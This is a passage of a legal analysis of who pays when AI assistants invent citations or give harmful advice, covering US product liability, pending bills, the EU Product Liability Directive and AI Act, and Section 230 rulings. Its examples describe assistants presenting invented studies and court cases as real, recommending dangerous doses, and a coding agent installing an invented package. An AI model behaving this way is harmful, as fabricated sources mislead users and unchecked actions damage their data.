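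On this argument, OpenAI should have foreseen that people would bring active legal disputes to ChatGPT, because it had advertised that the model could pass the bar exam. It could have built in automatic refusals of tailored legal advice, had the assistant disclose what it did not know about the court and the local rules, and submitted the system to outside vetting. Banning legal reliance in the terms of service would not excuse the failure to take these measures, because a manufacturer cannot disclaim liability for a dangerous design.

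*Designed to Cross* concedes that no court has yet applied product law to generative AI in this setting. Its claim that the alternative design existed in 2012 is doubtful. A proposal existed then, but a claimant would need evidence that a system can tell legal information from legal advice in ordinary conversation without refusing many harmless questions. The theory also has little bearing on invented citations, since the paper says the underlying failure in *Nippon Life* was not hallucination.

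The most serious objection to Nippon Life's claim is the economic loss rule. The company is claiming money it spent on lawyers, and nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, strict product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not financial loss alone. Section 402A refers to "physical harm", which includes damage to a user's land or belongings, as from a bad animal feed or weedkiller, according to an official comment quoted in *Winter*. The US Supreme Court applied the rule to ships in *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on several oil tankers had broken down and damaged only themselves, so the companies that chartered the ships could not recover repair costs or lost income through product liability.

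Suppose an assistant invents a field trial in support of a weedkiller. One farmer sprays it and loses a crop worth $10,000, which is property damage. A neighbour spends $10,000 on the same product, and it does nothing. The neighbour has lost the same amount because of the same false reference, but has no strict liability claim.

Courts usually give two reasons for the rule. Buyers can protect themselves against financial loss by negotiating a warranty, and liability for purely financial loss could grow without limit. The first reason is weak for AI assistants because an ordinary user cannot negotiate with the developer, and a user's opponent in a lawsuit has no contract with the developer. The second, which was also Cardozo's worry, is strong for a model that answers millions of people.

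The economic loss rule bars most product liability claims over invented citations, even if a court accepts that the assistant is a product and that its lack of a citation lookup is a defect. The losses in Charlotin's database are mostly legal fees, fines and failed claims. People with such losses must rely on claims that allow recovery for purely financial harm, such as negligent misrepresentation, or on new legislation.

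### Bills that would change the law

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would remove both main obstacles by classifying AI systems as products and defining harm to include "financial or reputational injury". A claimant could sue a developer in federal court for a careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The bill would keep the alternative-design test except where a design is manifestly unreasonable. Its definition of design includes unexpected behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed the model to invent cases.

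The bill would also impose strict liability for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to use. It does not specify when an answer that costs someone only money would count as dangerous. If courts read the phrase broadly, developers would have to pay even for the one fabrication in 5,000 that no reasonable design prevents. If courts read it narrowly, claimants would need to prove carelessness in most cases.

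Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law and would set a four-year limit for suing. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

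Newer federal proposals are less clearly relevant. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help an opposing litigant who has to answer invented cases, but the draft focuses on harm caused by AI agents. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy covers hacking incidents involving agents, not false answers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

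Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were also debating in September whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. The same draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft's effect on users would depend heavily on whether it also displaced ordinary state claims for defective products.

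A New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would place responsibility on the deployer. Organisations with more than 20 employees could not disclaim liability when a chatbot acting for them gives false information that causes financial loss. They could avoid liability by correcting the information and making good the harm within 30 days of notice. The original text excludes developers that license their chatbots to such organisations. The bill would therefore help the customer who was promised a refund, but probably not the client whose lawyer used a general assistant.

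The bill has made little progress. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) shows an amended version in an Assembly committee. The Senate version came close to a vote in 2025 but was back in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668*. Both will lapse at the end of the two-year session unless the legislature passes them.

### The patient's injury and the client's lost money

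The economic loss rule does not bar the patient's claim in the third test case, because the $40,000 of hospital costs resulted from a bodily injury. As in negligence, the patient's best argument is that the assistant did not check the dose against a medicines database. This is an argument about design, as *Garcia* requires. California's rule on the burden of proof would make it a good place to bring the case. Law360 reports that the Florida pastor suing OpenAI over health advice filed there. A court that followed *Jones* would still dismiss the strict liability claim on the ground that a dose is information, however the patient described the defect.

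The client in the first test case lost $50,000 but suffered no injury or property damage, so the client could recover nothing under strict liability. Nor could the lawyer recover the $5,000 fine. The missing lookup is still a much clearer defect in the client's case than in the patient's, because a lookup would have exposed the invented precedent before the lawyer filed it, whereas the patient might have taken the same dose without the study. The AI LEAD Act would let the client sue the developer for the $50,000, but the client would still have to prove the case within a case, as in a malpractice claim against the lawyer.

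## The European Union's product liability and AI rules

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers, including software developers, pay for harm caused by defective products without proof that they were careless. Member states must write the Directive's rules into their own law by 9 December 2026, and may not make the protection stronger or weaker unless the Directive allows it.

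The Directive will help only a minority of people misled by fabricated references. It compensates injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but most of these people lose only money. Even an injured user must answer the argument that a false reference is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product.

### When the new rules apply

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text applied to products supplied "after" that day and kept the old law for products supplied before it, so neither covered products supplied on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

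Which law applies depends on when the product was supplied, so an assistant launched in 2025 stays under the old law even if it invents a study in 2027. The old law defined products as movable things plus electricity, which left room to argue about whether software counted.

A later update can bring an older assistant under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns manufacturers about this. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial if it meets two conditions:

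1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Under recital 40, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, the modified system counts as newly supplied when the change happens, even if the change comes from an AI system's continuous learning.

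The test fits AI assistants badly. Developers often replace the model behind an assistant. If the new model invents fewer references, the developer could argue that the replacement doesn't increase any risk, so the old law still applies. A user could reply that the new model is a new product, or that it creates a new hazard because it answers medical questions the old one refused. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds the same difficulty with a similar test in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. That test suits separate software patches better than systems that keep changing.

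### Software is a product, but information is not

Article 4 of the Directive lists software among products, and recital 13 names AI systems as an example. Software counts whether it runs on the user's device or the developer's servers. An assistant that costs nothing also counts if the developer supplies it as part of a business. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

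Recital 13 also contains the sentence developers are most likely to rely on: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The recital lists media files, e-books and source code as examples of content outside the rules.

### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim under the Directive, so a company that loses data or property cannot. Article 6 limits claims to injury or death, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

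| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury, or medically recognised harm to mental health | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life | Yes |
| Damage to a machine that its owner uses only for work | No |
| Deletion of private photographs | Yes |
| Deletion of a file that its owner uses partly for work | No |
| Money lost without any of the damage above | No |

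A claimant who suffers a covered kind of damage can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether they can also recover for pain and suffering. The old law's €500 deduction for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so small claims become more worthwhile.

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss. A worker who takes a harmful dose and misses a month's pay can claim the pay because the loss results from an injury, but a worker who loses a job over a report that cited an invented study cannot claim for that loss. The exclusion also covers the shop customer's $600 and the $30,000 that an opponent spends exposing invented cases. On this point, European law allows no more recovery than the American economic loss rule.

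### Defects and warnings

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular user expected.

The standard for a defect concerns safety, not usefulness. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, explains that usefulness is excluded because treating a lack of it as a defect would lead to claims for purely financial loss. An assistant that invents court cases is a poor research tool but not unsafe in this sense, whereas one that recommends dangerous doses is unsafe whether or not it cites a study.

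Most American states require a claimant to show that a safer design was available. The ELI reads Article 7 as possibly allowing a simpler test, in which a court asks whether the product poses a risk that people can reasonably expect to be absent. A developer with the best available reference lookup might then still have to pay when the one invented reference in 5,000 gets through and injures somebody. But the ELI urges caution, because some software errors are unavoidable and the public can't expect absolute safety. Lawyers also disagree about whether judges may weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that.

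The standard can rise after launch. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product, Article 7 lets a court consider what people could expect up to the moment that control ended. A developer controls a hosted assistant for as long as it runs, so a court could apply the expectations of 2028 to an assistant launched in 2026. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Warnings matter less here than in *Walters* or the Hangzhou case. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every possible side effect. A notice under each answer that the assistant may make mistakes would therefore not excuse the manufacturer if the assistant gives dangerous doses. Under the same recital, manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable lapses, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration.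 A user's failure to open a link seems just as foreseeable, since participants in experiments rarely checked citations.

### Who has to pay

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts its own name on an assistant built on an American developer's model, and the assistant recommends a harmful dose to a customer. Several companies could be liable under Article 8.

The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns firms that selling AI agents under their own brand makes them manufacturers too. The developer is liable as a component maker if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. The patient can claim the full loss from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. Because the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the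 EU, if it has one. A mere distributor is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of the patient's request.

The developer has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the pharmacy's design or instructions, for example because the pharmacy had switched off the search tool that the model needed to check medical sources.

A business also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. A firm that retrains a model on its own documents and makes it riskier could fall under this rule. The firm is not liable if it proves that the defect was in a part it had not changed. This may be hard to prove for a language model, because retraining on one subject can alter answers on another.

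### Evidence and presumptions

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A European claimant does not need to prove carelessness and can get help proving a defect. Under Article 9, once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the defendant must compile for the case, which might include a table of how often its model invented medical sources in tests.

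The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases this burden with presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence.
- It presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of damage suffered.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
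- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, a court presumes a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The European Parliament and Council give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, which leads to a presumption that the product is defective. The European Law Institute notes that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. Invented references meet that requirement better than most wrong answers, since no assistant should present a non-existent study as real. But the malfunction must also have caused the damage, and a patient's injury may come from the dose rather than the invented study.

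The last presumption could matter a great deal in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Evidence suggesting a 60% chance that an assistant's defect caused an injury might fail under the ordinary standard but succeed under Article 10. The claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI system works. A court might still refuse to apply the presumption if the doubt is about what the patient would have done without the study, because technical complexity does not cause that difficulty.

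### Defences and the user's own carelessness

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and the manufacturer still controls these, as it does with a hosted assistant.

Under Recital 32 of the final text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. This weighs against another argument a developer might make, that it cannot control a model's unpredictable answers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises that argument as one possible reading of the reform.

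Another defence applies if no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Researchers have documented invented references for years, so no developer could plausibly say the general problem was undiscoverable. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that the national drafts already differed on it.

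A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A user who ignored a specific warning beside a dose could likewise lose part of the award, even though the warning did not make the assistant safe. But a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

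Article 15 and recital 56 bar the developer's terms of service from excluding or limiting this liability, and national law can't cap it. The claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### Whether an invented reference is information or the effect of software

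The Court of Justice decided the closest case under the old law. In a column in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*, a member of a religious order recommended horseradish poultices for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

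The injured reader could not rely on product liability. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the advice as a service and the printed newspaper as merely its medium. The advice did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, so it was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The court left open claims based on fault or contract.

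A developer can build its defence on this case in four steps:

1. Information is not a product.
2. A reference, and the advice it supports, are information.
3. The user was hurt by following that information, like the newspaper's reader.
4. The Directive therefore does not apply.

An injured user can answer with a different argument:

1. An AI system is a product, even when people use it over the internet.
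2. The false reference exists only because the system generated it.
3. A tendency to invent references is a characteristic of the system.
4. Harm that results from this tendency is therefore harm caused by a product.

Recital 13 supports the first step of both arguments. They differ at the second step, over whether "information" includes text that software generates or only content that somebody else has put into the software.

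The ELI favours the user's answer and illustrates it with variations on the horseradish case. If a social media platform merely displays another person's recipe with the wrong time, the platform should have the same protection as a book. If the platform's AI system writes the recipe from various sources and gets the time wrong, the Directive applies because the system's own functioning caused the injury. It also applies if faulty training makes the system keep selecting the one dangerous version among many correct ones. In the ELI's view, this division also avoids a clash with the EU's separate exemption for services that host other people's content.

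Developers can reasonably object that Recital 13 contains no exception for generated information, even though legislators adopted the final text almost two years after ChatGPT appeared. The ELI's division would also make a company strictly liable for an AI system's error, while a newspaper that printed the same sentence would not be.

However, the recital's examples are all fixed content, and the Directive does not exclude information in every case. Recital 17 treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, so false data can make the system defective. The reasoning in *KRONE* also fits an assistant poorly, because an invented study results from how the model works, whereas a newspaper prints a false column in the same way as a correct one. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with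 the outcome of *KRONE* but not with all of the court's arguments.

The user therefore has the better argument on invented references, though the Court of Justice has yet to rule on it. If the Court accepted it, a developer might, oddly, owe nothing when its assistant accurately quotes a dangerous dose from a real web page but owe full compensation when the assistant invents both the dose and the page. That would give developers a reason to show users real sources instead of answering from a model's memory.

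The developer's argument is weakest when the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the reference. If a coding agent invents a package name and installs whatever package has that name, it causes damage by running commands, and the programmer may never have read the name.

#### Product or service

A developer could also argue that it provides a service, as the Hangzhou court held under Chinese law. The Directive covers software that people use over the internet but not services as such. The ELI tentatively proposes to separate the two by asking who is mainly using the software. A person who drives their own car is using a product, for example, while a taxi passenger is buying a service. For software, the tests are who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the instructions, and who checks the result.

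When a patient asks a general assistant a question, the situation meets all four tests, so the assistant is a product. If a doctor consults the assistant and then advises the patient, the doctor provides a service, but the developer has still supplied the doctor with a product.

Even if a court called the assistant a service, the user could cite *Veedfald* (2001) to argue that a developer that uses its own model to provide a service is liable as the model's manufacturer. In that case, the Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a Danish health authority had made for use in its own hospitals. The ELI doubts that the court would extend the ruling to software so closely tied to a service.

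### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives an injured person no right to compensation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules, but the victim must sue under another law. The EU's law on online platforms, by contrast, has an article on compensation for users.

The AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or supply them under their own names, and on deployers, who use the systems in their work. A lawyer who drafts with an assistant is a deployer. In the version adopted in 2024, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks and achieve a suitable level of accuracy, and their deployers must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not ordinary research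 tools for lawyers. None of these rules specifically requires an assistant to look up its references.

Not all of the duties apply yet. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that amendments that year weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. The Commission's original proposal for those amendments would have postponed the high-risk rules. A claimant who relies on the Act must therefore show that the duty was in force when the company allegedly broke it.

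Breaking an AI rule can support the presumption of a defect under Article 10, but only if the rule exists to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The duty to reveal that a chatbot is AI mainly protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, so breaching it does little to support a claim over a harmful dose. The accuracy rules for high-risk systems fit such a claim better, but most general assistants are not high-risk.

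A breach of the AI Act can also be evidence of fault under national law. In Germany, anyone who carelessly breaks a law that protects other people must pay for the resulting harm, which can include purely financial loss. A claimant would first have to persuade a court that the particular duty in the Act protects individuals.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. AI companies focused on it while the Product Liability Directive passed with little attention, according to *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal (IADC, *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*). It formally withdrew the directive on 6 October 2025 because it expected no agreement between Parliament and the member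 states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

The proposal would have helped claimants get evidence and created a presumption about causation. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty, that this carelessness had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed a causal link between the carelessness and the output.

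That would have done little for people misled by fabricated references. Claimants can already prove fairly easily that a missing lookup led to an invented case. They would still have had to prove that the invented case caused their loss, which is usually harder. A recital in the proposal also excluded damage from a person's own decision after an AI system had merely given information or advice. This exclusion would have applied to most users who trust a false reference.

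National law therefore governs negligence claims, and the rules differ by country. Germany's general negligence rule covers harm to life, health, freedom and property, but not purely financial loss. France's general rule covers any damage caused by fault, including financial loss. So a French user who lost money because of an invented reference can bring a negligence claim against the developer, but must prove fault and causation without the Directive's presumptions.

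Some politicians want to revive the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps its withdrawal left. Stanciuc reports that in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act offers no compensation to people who are injured.

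### Which countries are ready

Some member states will miss the 9 December deadline. The German parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules take effect on time (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). But Januschewsky found that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

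The other reports are older. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* recorded the first adoption by a member state around the start of 2026 and noted that Northern Ireland must also apply the Directive. By June, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among the countries that had published drafts, according to Jones Day. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found during the summer that Bulgaria, Estonia and France were still preparing and that Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

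If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, an injured user there can be left without the new rights. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in that country cannot sue a developer directly under it. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

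### The client's $50,000

In the first test case, the client cannot recover the $50,000 under the Directive, and the lawyer cannot recover the $5,000 fine, because both are pure economic loss. The ELI gives lawyers who draft briefs with generative AI as an example of service providers, so the lawyer does not become liable as a manufacturer. The client's natural claim is against the lawyer under national law.

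### The patient's hospital costs

The patient in the third test case has a much better claim in the European Union than in the United States. The new rules cover this kind of injury, the patient need not prove that the developer was careless, and a general warning is no defence. If the rules apply to the assistant and the Court of Justice accepts that generated advice can make it defective, the developer should normally bear the $40,000.

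As in an American claim, the wrong dose is a better basis for the case than the invented study. If a court found that the assistant was defective because it gives wrong doses, it could presume that the defect caused the overdose, since such a defect typically causes this kind of injury. Inventing studies does not typically cause injury on its own. National courts will also decide whether the patient's choice to take the medicine breaks the causal link.

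In much of Europe, a public health insurer would have paid most of the hospital bill. Article 5 of the Directive lets the insurer bring the claim if national law transfers the patient's rights to it. Insurers have lawyers and see many similar injuries, so they may be more likely than patients to sue an AI developer under the Directive.

### The programmer's photographs and client files

In the fourth test case, the programmer can claim for the family photographs but not for the client files, because the Directive covers only data not used for professional purposes. Coverage depends on how the data is used, so family photographs on a work laptop still count, but a photograph that also appears on the programmer's business website probably does not.

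The photographs may have little market value. The programmer can recover the cost of restoring them but has no loss to claim if a free backup exists. If they are permanently lost, national law determines whether the programmer receives anything for their sentimental value. Suppose a specialist charges $1,000 to recover the whole disk, and half of the work is on client files. A court might award $500, but the Directive leaves the calculation to national law.

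The programmer must also show that inventing a package name made the assistant unsafe. This is a reasonable argument because the invented name gave a stranger the chance to attack. The stranger's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, but the programmer's own failure to examine the package might. The Directive normally does not cover an index that only hosts free packages without commercial activity. The programmer would have to claim for the lost client files under national law. A German court, for example, might treat deleted files as damage to the disk that held them.

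## Whose statement it is, and the limits of platform immunity

Platform immunity rules can protect online services, such as social networks and search engines, from liability for content that others supply. An assistant that invents a source is not passing on anyone else's content, so these rules probably don't protect its developer. But no American appeals court has decided this question, and the answer may be different when an assistant repeats an error from a real website.

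### The two questions in Section 230

The main American rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Its central sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". In an example from Reason, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the post, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

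The defendant must run an "interactive computer service", which websites and apps nearly always do. As Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* explains, two further questions remain:

1. Does the claim treat the service as the publisher or speaker of the information?
2. Did somebody else provide the information?

Section 230 protects the service only if the answer to both is yes.

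The answer to the first question depends on the claim. A customer who sues over a chatbot's careless false statement treats the company as its speaker, but one who sues over a broken promise may not. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court let Facebook users argue that Meta had broken its own promise to act against scam advertisements, although Section 230 barred their other claims. Design claims can also succeed at this stage, as they did in the Massachusetts case over Instagram features that allegedly harm children. The distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its content could therefore help a misled user here too, although the developer would reply that the lack of a citation lookup caused harm only through the chatbot's words.

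Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore provide the same statement, and a service that helps to write it can lose its protection. Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A website meets that test if it adds the defamatory accusation to a post, but not if it only corrects the spelling.

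### Four kinds of output

Suppose a real web page wrongly says that a herbal tea is safe to drink with a heart medicine. A user asks an assistant about the tea, relies on the answer and falls ill. Section 230 might apply differently to four possible answers.

| The assistant's answer | Who supplied the false content | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the page word for word | The website | Likely |
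| Summarises the page accurately | The website supplied the claim and the assistant the wording | Uncertain |
| Summarises the page and adds that the tea can replace the medicine | The assistant, as far as the addition goes | Unlikely for the addition |
| Cites a clinical trial that nobody carried out | The assistant | Unlikely |

The accurate summary is the hardest of these to classify. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a platform's summary of its users' reviews may count as new content. But the dangerous part of the summary is the claim that the tea is safe, which the website made first. The developer should have protection if a court asks who contributed the harmful element, but not if it asks who wrote the sentence.

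### Whether an invented reference has another author

The argument against immunity is simple when the cited case does not exist. No court decided it and no website published it. The user asked for a real case and did not supply the invented name. The developer's system combined the name, court and date, so the developer cannot point to another content provider.

Many lawyers expect courts to accept this. Fortune (2025) quotes an expert who thinks Section 230's protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", though the same expert said no court had definitively settled the issue. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling. According to GZERO Media, he said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*,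 also argues that Section 230 does not protect chatbots, but Baughman represents a man who is suing Google over one.

The best contrary argument is that an assistant only recombines what other people supply. Its model learned from text that others wrote, and the user's request determines the subject of each answer. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter apply a version of this argument to tools that write advertisements. They reason that the law should treat such a tool as neutral because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

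An older case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), offers some support. Somebody created a fake dating profile of an actress, partly by choosing answers from the website's menus, and the Ninth Circuit protected the website because the user had selected the content. More recently, a federal judge in California described personalised social media feeds as "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to the second part of Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). That ruling concerned free speech and is under appeal, and those feeds select posts that people have already written.

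The remix argument is strongest when the user supplies the falsehood, as when a restaurant owner asks an assistant to write that a competitor's kitchen has rats. It is much weaker when the assistant invents a precedent. The model learned legal language from real judgments, but the judges who wrote them did not write the invented case. Even if the user and the websites share responsibility, the developer can still be responsible "in part", which is enough for it to count as a content provider.

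Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers generative AI but has not. Fortune reports that Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

### *Forrest* and *Bouck*

The closest American rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. From 2019, advertisements on Facebook falsely showed the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest endorsing cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. Forrest sued, and in 2022 a California state court dismissed the complaint, mainly because of Section 230. He amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

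On 17 June 2024 that court let the main claims continue. Forrest alleged that Meta's software assembled advertisements from material that scammers uploaded, and used generative AI to produce versions likely to attract more attention. Judge Pitts held that it was a disputed question of fact whether these were neutral tools that scammers misused or contributed to the unlawful content. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* criticises the ruling because Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked. It adds that courts have used the phrase "neutral tools" for years without defining it.

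On 10 August 2026, the court in this case found Meta grossly negligent for failing to preserve data about how its tools had changed the advertisements. Where complete delivery data is missing, the court will assume that every change the tools created for an advertisement appeared in it. A developer that blames a website for an assistant's error will likewise need records showing what the assistant retrieved from that website.

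*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, deals more directly with AI-written text. Facebook and Instagram advertisements had led investors to investment groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images. In an experiment described in the ruling, a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns. The tool also produced slogans the journalist had not written, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system".

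Chief Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced such language without inspiration from the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). This reasoning applies even more strongly when a legal assistant invents a case, because the scammers wanted a fraudulent advertisement, while the assistant's user wants a real precedent.

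On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Financial professionals claimed that Meta had helped spread advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing shares. They did not allege that Meta's AI had written any of the content, and Section 230 protected Meta. Together, the two rulings distinguish writing a false statement from spreading it.

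On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law group claims over false statements connected with buying securities. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* explains that the successful argument against immunity also defeated the claim, because if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the lawsuit was about Meta's own false statements to people buying shares. Another judge followed this reasoning in two similar cases in July.

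The dismissal does not undo the March reasoning on Section 230, but that reasoning has limited weight. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Baran and colleagues say it was unprecedented for him to treat the text as Meta's own creation, and argue that Meta's contribution to the advertisements would have been enough for him to rule against it.

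### Chatbot answers and the missing appeal rulings

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), from the Delaware Superior Court, is the newest American ruling about a chatbot's answers. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says Google's former chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss his defamation claim, acknowledging that the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reports. The decision lets the case continue but does not make Google liable.

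In a Minnesota case, the solar company Wolf River Electric says that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state attorney general. According to PPC Land, former customers told the company that they had cancelled contracts after reading about the supposed lawsuit. The company is suing over its own losses, but the customers who believed the false answer are not claiming anything. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* had already rejected a similar claim on grounds of defamation law, not immunity.

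Appeal courts have considered algorithms that recommend other people's posts, and they disagree even about those. The Second and Ninth Circuits protected such recommendations in 2019. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that Section 230 did not cover the app's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video to a child. None of these cases involved an answer that a model had written. Appeal courts have yet to settle several questions:

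- whether an assistant's answer can ever count as information from another provider
- whether an accurate summary has the same protection as a quotation
- how much a user must put into a request before the answer becomes the user's own content
- whether a complaint about a missing citation lookup treats the developer as a publisher.

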